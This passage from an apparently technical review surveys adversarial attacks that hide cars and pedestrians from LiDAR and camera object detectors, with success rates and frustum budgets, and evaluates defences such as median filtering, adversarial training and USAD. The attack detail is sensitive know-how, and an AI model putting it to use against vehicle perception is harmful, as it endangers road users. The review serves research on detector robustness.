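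To attack a new scene, the program divides the view into wedges one degree wide, called frustums. It uses the class map to score the points in each frustum, then shifts or removes all the points in the highest-scoring frustums. The next table gives the share of targeted objects that disappeared. The detector for the cars was PointPillars. The comparison attacks simulate earlier methods and target the middle of the object.

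| Target | Frustums changed | Guided by the map | Best comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars 5 to 8 metres away, nuScenes | 20 | 96.55% | 78.29% |
| Cars 5 to 8 metres away, KITTI | 20 | About 88% | About 30 points lower |
| Pedestrians up to 20 metres away, KITTI | 3 | 97.00% | 74.25% |

You, Xu and Demetriou summarise their results as "over 95% degradation" with 25% to 50% fewer regions affected. They don't define degradation, but the figures match the share of targeted objects that disappeared. If that is what they mean, the claim is false for KITTI cars at 20 frustums, though at 30 the attack hid about 99% of them. The 25% to 50% reduction is because the attack needed only 15 frustums on KITTI and 10 on nuScenes to match the success of the comparison attacks at 20.

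These budgets are less sparse than they look. The region around a nearby car spans about 50 frustums, so 20 frustums cover about 40% of its width. At a distance of 10 metres, three frustums span about half a metre, roughly the width of a person. Attacks limited to five frustums hid 94.5% of cars about 25 metres away, but five frustums span 2.2 metres at that distance, which is wider than most cars.

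The attack needed 30 frustums to hide every KITTI car when it followed the saliency map and 50 when it chose them at random. A simple rule, such as starting at the car's visible edges, might work as well, but the study doesn't test this.

### What carries over is the location

You, Xu and Demetriou also swapped the maps between datasets. They attacked cars detected by PointPillars, again with 20 frustums.

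| Map made from | KITTI cars hidden | nuScenes cars hidden |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.42% | 96.64% |
| nuScenes | 83.82% | 96.04% |
| Both | 88.15% | 96.90% |

Using the other dataset's map weakened the attack by less than 5 percentage points on KITTI and not at all on nuScenes. KITTI uses a 64-beam LiDAR and nuScenes a 32-beam one, so the maps also carried over between LiDAR models. The swapped maps give the fairer test, because the researchers tested each unswapped map on the same dataset they used to make it.

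The maps also worked across detectors. With 30 frustums on KITTI, attacks guided by the PointPillars map hid 94.84% of cars from SECOND, more than the 88.12% hidden using SECOND's own map. Attacks guided by SECOND's map hid 97.63% of cars from PointPillars, compared with 98.88% using PointPillars' own map. The maps may therefore show where cars reflect the laser rather than what a particular detector relies on. A map based only on point counts would be a useful control.

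In all these tests, only the location of the weak regions carried over. The attack still had to find the object in each new scene, look up its frustums and change the points there. But it didn't have to optimise those changes, since shifting points worked about as well as removing them.

### Could one map work for camera images?

A class map would be harder to use on photographs. LiDAR measures positions in metres, so a car has the same length and width at any distance. In a photograph, the same car may be 400 pixels wide or 40, and it may appear from the front, side or rear. Even if an attacker stretched every box to a standard grid, a strip 4 pixels wide on the large car would be less than half a pixel wide on the small one. Different views would probably also need different maps.

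Poor alignment can matter even with LiDAR. When You, Xu and Demetriou moved the grid about 20 centimetres to the right, success fell from 99.16% to 72.25%. Moving it left reduced success only to 92.89%. Errors of the same size in the object's estimated position reduced success by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers don't explain the difference.

Aircraft photographed from above are an easier case, because the camera always sees the same side. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a query attack that slides plain coloured squares over an aircraft and records how the detector responds. The attack marks the most sensitive region, leaves the square there and searches for the next region. It can also use one map shared by all aircraft, which avoids repeating this search for each one, and Guo and colleagues report that it remains competitive when it does. It still has to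 optimise the positions and colours of its small patches after using the map. They tested the attack only on aircraft.

The other difficulty is choosing colours. Crude changes were enough on LiDAR but rarely worked in Navaratnarajah's tests on photographs. An attacker could get the mask from a transferred map but would still need gradients or queries to find good pixel values.

A finished perturbation also has to work at the scale of the new images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) added a preprocessing step to patch training to improve transfer from low-resolution datasets such as COCO to high-resolution ones. Applying the step with a probability of 0.5 gave the best overall transfer. In a few cases, a patch trained only on low-resolution images did slightly better on low-resolution datasets.

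Some patches work on two sensors at once, such as those in *CDUPatch* (2025), which attack detectors that use visible and infrared images together. On vehicles filmed from drones, a patch built for YOLOv5 also succeeded 57.4% of the time on YOLOv3 and 48.4% on YOLOv8. But these patches are designed for both sensors, so the result doesn't show that a patch made for an ordinary camera would also work in infrared. A finished digital perturbation can't carry over between a camera and a LiDAR sensor, because camera perturbations consist of colour values and LiDAR perturbations consist of changes to points in space.

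## Which defences work against sparse attacks?

A median filter removes most isolated pixel changes, at least when the attacker doesn't expect it. Training on attacked images has made classifiers much harder to fool with sparse attacks and detectors much harder to fool with dense ones. No one appears to have tested a detector trained on scattered sparse attacks.

### Filtering, resizing and compression

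A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose an attacker turns one pixel white in a grey area:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&102&99\\101&255&98\\103&100&97\end{pmatrix}$$

The median of these nine values is 100, so the white pixel disappears. To control the result, the attacker has to change at least five of the nine pixels. If an attack changes a random 0.5% of the pixels in a 640 × 640 image, it is very unlikely that any 3 × 3 window contains five changed pixels. A line one pixel thick fills only three pixels of a window, so the filter removes it except where it crosses another line, but a line three pixels thick survives.

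Resizing averages a changed pixel with its unchanged neighbours. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths. A change of 100 to one pixel spreads over all 64 patterns, at a strength of about 12.5 each. At medium quality, the rounding steps for the finest patterns are often 50 or more, so much of the change is lost.

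In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024), median filtering restored a classifier's original prediction on 98% of the images from a pixel attack, but on only 9% of those from DeepFool, a dense attack. However, the filtered images differed from the originals about 15 times as much, on average, as the attacked images did.

It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy on clean images. A contestant in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reported no drop in accuracy for classifiers. The drop could be larger for a detector that has to find distant pedestrians, whose arms and legs may be only a pixel or two wide.

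### Attackers who expect the filter

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked the filter and classifier together, so the attack could search for changes that survive filtering. It used filters of up to 5 × 5 pixels on handwritten digits and a 2 × 2 filter on CIFAR-10. The successful changes were no larger than those needed without a filter. But the paper measured their size in L2 and did not limit the number of pixels changed, so filtering might still make sparse attacks harder.

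A sparse attacker would have to cluster the pixel changes for them to survive the filter, and clustered changes seem to do less damage to detectors. Sparse-PGD, for example, harmed YOLOv8-M far less with small patches than with scattered pixels. A filter might therefore help even against an attacker who knows about it, although that test didn't include a filter.

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test on a detector. Their outline attack allowed for JPEG compression and still hid more than 90% of people from Faster R-CNN.

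### Adversarial training and the trouble with shortcuts

Adversarial training attacks images during training and teaches the model the right answers for the attacked images. It is slow because each attack takes many steps. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried to cut each attack to one step for classifiers. They used CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images and tested the models with sparse-AutoAttack, which could change up to 20 pixels (2%) in each image.

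| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 20 steps | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| Best method with 20 steps | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Loss smoothing, 1 step | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

Plain one-step training produced a model with 0.0% accuracy under attack. Yet the same model correctly classified 90.4% of images from the one-step attack, compared with 77.5% of clean images, because it had learned to recognise that one attack. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting.

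With dense attacks, this failure usually happens because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tried weaker versions of the sparse changes, but these didn't fool the model much either. The stronger attacks changed very different pixels from the one-step attack, so the one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels. This is why remedies that adjust the size of the changes did not solve the problem.

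The best pixels to attack can also change abruptly when the model's weights change slightly, which makes training unstable. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two dense attacks on a CIFAR-10 image with a limit of 8/255 per value are at most about 3.5 apart in L2 distance. Two sparse attacks that each change 120 pixels, the largest budget used in training, can be almost 27 apart if they change different pixels.

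Zhong and colleagues reduce these jumps by mixing the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L(x)+\alpha\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)$$

If α is 0.5 and the attacked image's loss rises from 1 to 3, the mixed loss rises by only 1. The full method also uses soft labels, such as "90% cat" instead of "100% cat", and adds random noise to the training images. Under attack, the mixed loss alone gave 2.6% accuracy, and soft labels alone gave 29.3%.

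The one-step method also worked on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. With 200 changed pixels, it kept 72.4% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the best 20-step method, but took 44 hours to train instead of 360. These accuracies may be too high, because the newer attack GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack in several settings.

Training a detector on sparse attacks could be very slow. The Sparse Category-wise Attack took at least 20 seconds per image, so attacking 5,000 training images once would take about 28 hours or more. A faster attack would help only if it still selected effective pixels to change.

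### Training detectors on several attacks

Winter and colleagues tested adversarial training by fine-tuning COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on attacked VOC photographs, then testing them on other VOC photographs. All the attacks were dense. The table shows mAP for OSFD, which distorts internal features, and for EBAD, which changes labels and could alter each pixel value by at most 50.

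| Detector and training images | Clean | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, clean | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| YOLOv3, OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| YOLOv3, EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| YOLOv3, 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, clean | 80.4 | 3.6 | 30.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, OSFD | 74.5 | 67.4 | 51.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, EBAD | 74.9 | 33.7 | 64.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD | 74.3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |

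The mix was best overall, though training on OSFD alone worked slightly better against OSFD, and training on EBAD alone worked slightly better against EBAD. Averaged over the study's eight attack settings, YOLOv3's mAP was about 70 with the mix and 67 with OSFD training alone. For Faster R-CNN, the averages were 68 and 65. On clean images, the mix lowered mAP by 2.8 points for YOLOv3 and 6.1 for Faster R-CNN.

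Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked images, because adding clean ones usually raises accuracy on clean images only slightly and reduces robustness much more. The trade-off looks less one-sided for Faster R-CNN. When only a quarter of its training images were attacked with OSFD, its clean mAP rose from 74.5 to 77.8, while its mAP under OSFD fell from 67.4 to 58.0.

The test images seem to target the original detectors rather than the retrained ones. YOLOv3 trained on the mix scored 73.7 on images from the weaker version of the context-aware attack, above its clean score of 73.0. That would be odd if the attack had used the retrained model's gradients. An attacker with access to the retrained detector would probably do more damage.

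The results also give little reason to think this training would stop a sparse attack. Faster R-CNN trained on EBAD still lost more than half of its mAP to OSFD, though both attacks are dense. A sparse attack differs from both at least as much as they differ from each other.

### USAD: testing a batch of images

A defender can also try to detect the attack without changing the model. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers by comparing a batch of incoming images with a set of known clean ones.

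USAD first measures how widely the classifier's internal features are spread in a set of clean images and in the new batch. For its kernel, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images. USAD then adds random noise to each image and measures how much its features change, since attacked images often lie close to a boundary between classes.

To test whether the combined difference is suspicious, the program pools the two sets and splits them at random many times. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the differences from the random splits, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

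USAD detected essentially every batch attacked with Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. However, even the smallest budget is 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, about twice the share that Sparse-RS changed in the BlackCAtt tests.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues also tested USAD against an attacker who knew about it and made dense changes while trying to keep USAD's measurements normal. USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of 10 images and 99.8% of batches of 20. It remains untested against a sparse attacker who knows about it.

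These batches contained only attacked images. In a test with dense changes, USAD's detection rate fell to 35.0% when 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean. When only 1% or 2% of images were attacked, USAD had limited power to detect the attack even in batches of 1,000. An attacker who alters one photograph to hide one pedestrian could therefore go unnoticed. USAD can also raise an alarm over harmless changes, so a street camera might trigger it at nightfall.

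Video may suit the method better, because an attacker often has to alter many frames. In a test with 65 videos and a sparse video attack, USAD detected 81.5% of the attacked clips with no false alarms. It compared 40-frame clips with clean clips of the same kind of activity, and a defender may not always have those clean clips.

### Could a saliency map raise the alarm?

An attack may also leave traces in the saliency map. A defender could measure how spread out the map is by its entropy:

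$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

$p_i$ is the share of the total saliency at position $i$. With four cells, the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one cell has all the saliency, to 2 bits, when all four have equal shares. An unusually low value might mean the detection depends on a few altered pixels, while a high value might mean the saliency is no longer concentrated.

This alarm is weak against vanishing attacks, because once the box is gone, there is no detection to explain. D-RISE can explain a box around a missed object, but the defender would have to know where to put it. Maps also vary widely between clean images, so a strict threshold could cause many false alarms. An attacker with the detector's weights could probably keep the entropy normal. Relevance Attack on Detectors already uses gradients to change a relevance map, and the same technique could keep a map looking ordinary. The alarm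 is hard to recommend without a test against an attacker who does this.

Jedi, a defence that Winter and colleagues describe, finds patches by measuring the image's entropy, because patches often contain unusually varied pixels. Scattered changes would be harder to find this way. An 8 × 8 window has an entropy of 6 bits if all 64 pixel values differ, but only about 0.12 bits if it is flat except for one changed pixel.

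Other alarms check whether the detected objects fit their surroundings. SCEME learns which combinations are normal, so it might flag a bus that the detector has labelled as a boat. ADC, a later attack, produces images that fool the detector and pass this kind of check.

### Would it help to rely on more of the object?

A larger minimal sufficient pixel set can make a detector easier to attack, while several separate sets should make it harder. For example, if a detector recognises a car only when it sees the wheels, windows and lights together, the attacker has to spoil only one of them. If any one of the three is enough, the attacker has to spoil them all.

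Developers could encourage such backups by hiding random parts of each object during training. The starfish photograph with four separate sufficient sets suggests that this could work. DETR, which uses the whole image for each prediction, also provides some indirect support, because it resisted square patches and grids better than most detectors. But Zhang and colleagues' optimised outline still hid nearly everyone from DETR.

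A related defence is to reduce a detector's reliance on the background. Winter and colleagues cite earlier work that limited the use of context during training to protect against patches placed outside an object's box. This could also help against BlackCAtt, since most of the sufficient sets that Navaratnarajah found were not fully inside the box. But context can also help a detector when an attack damages the object itself, as when ski poles help it find skis.

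Backups also help only if the attack works by destroying evidence. An attack can instead add evidence for a wrong answer. In one example, uncovering a few more pixels changed a classifier's answer from "ladybug" to "newt". Training with hidden parts wouldn't prepare a detector for that, but adversarial training could, because its images contain the misleading patterns that attacks produce.
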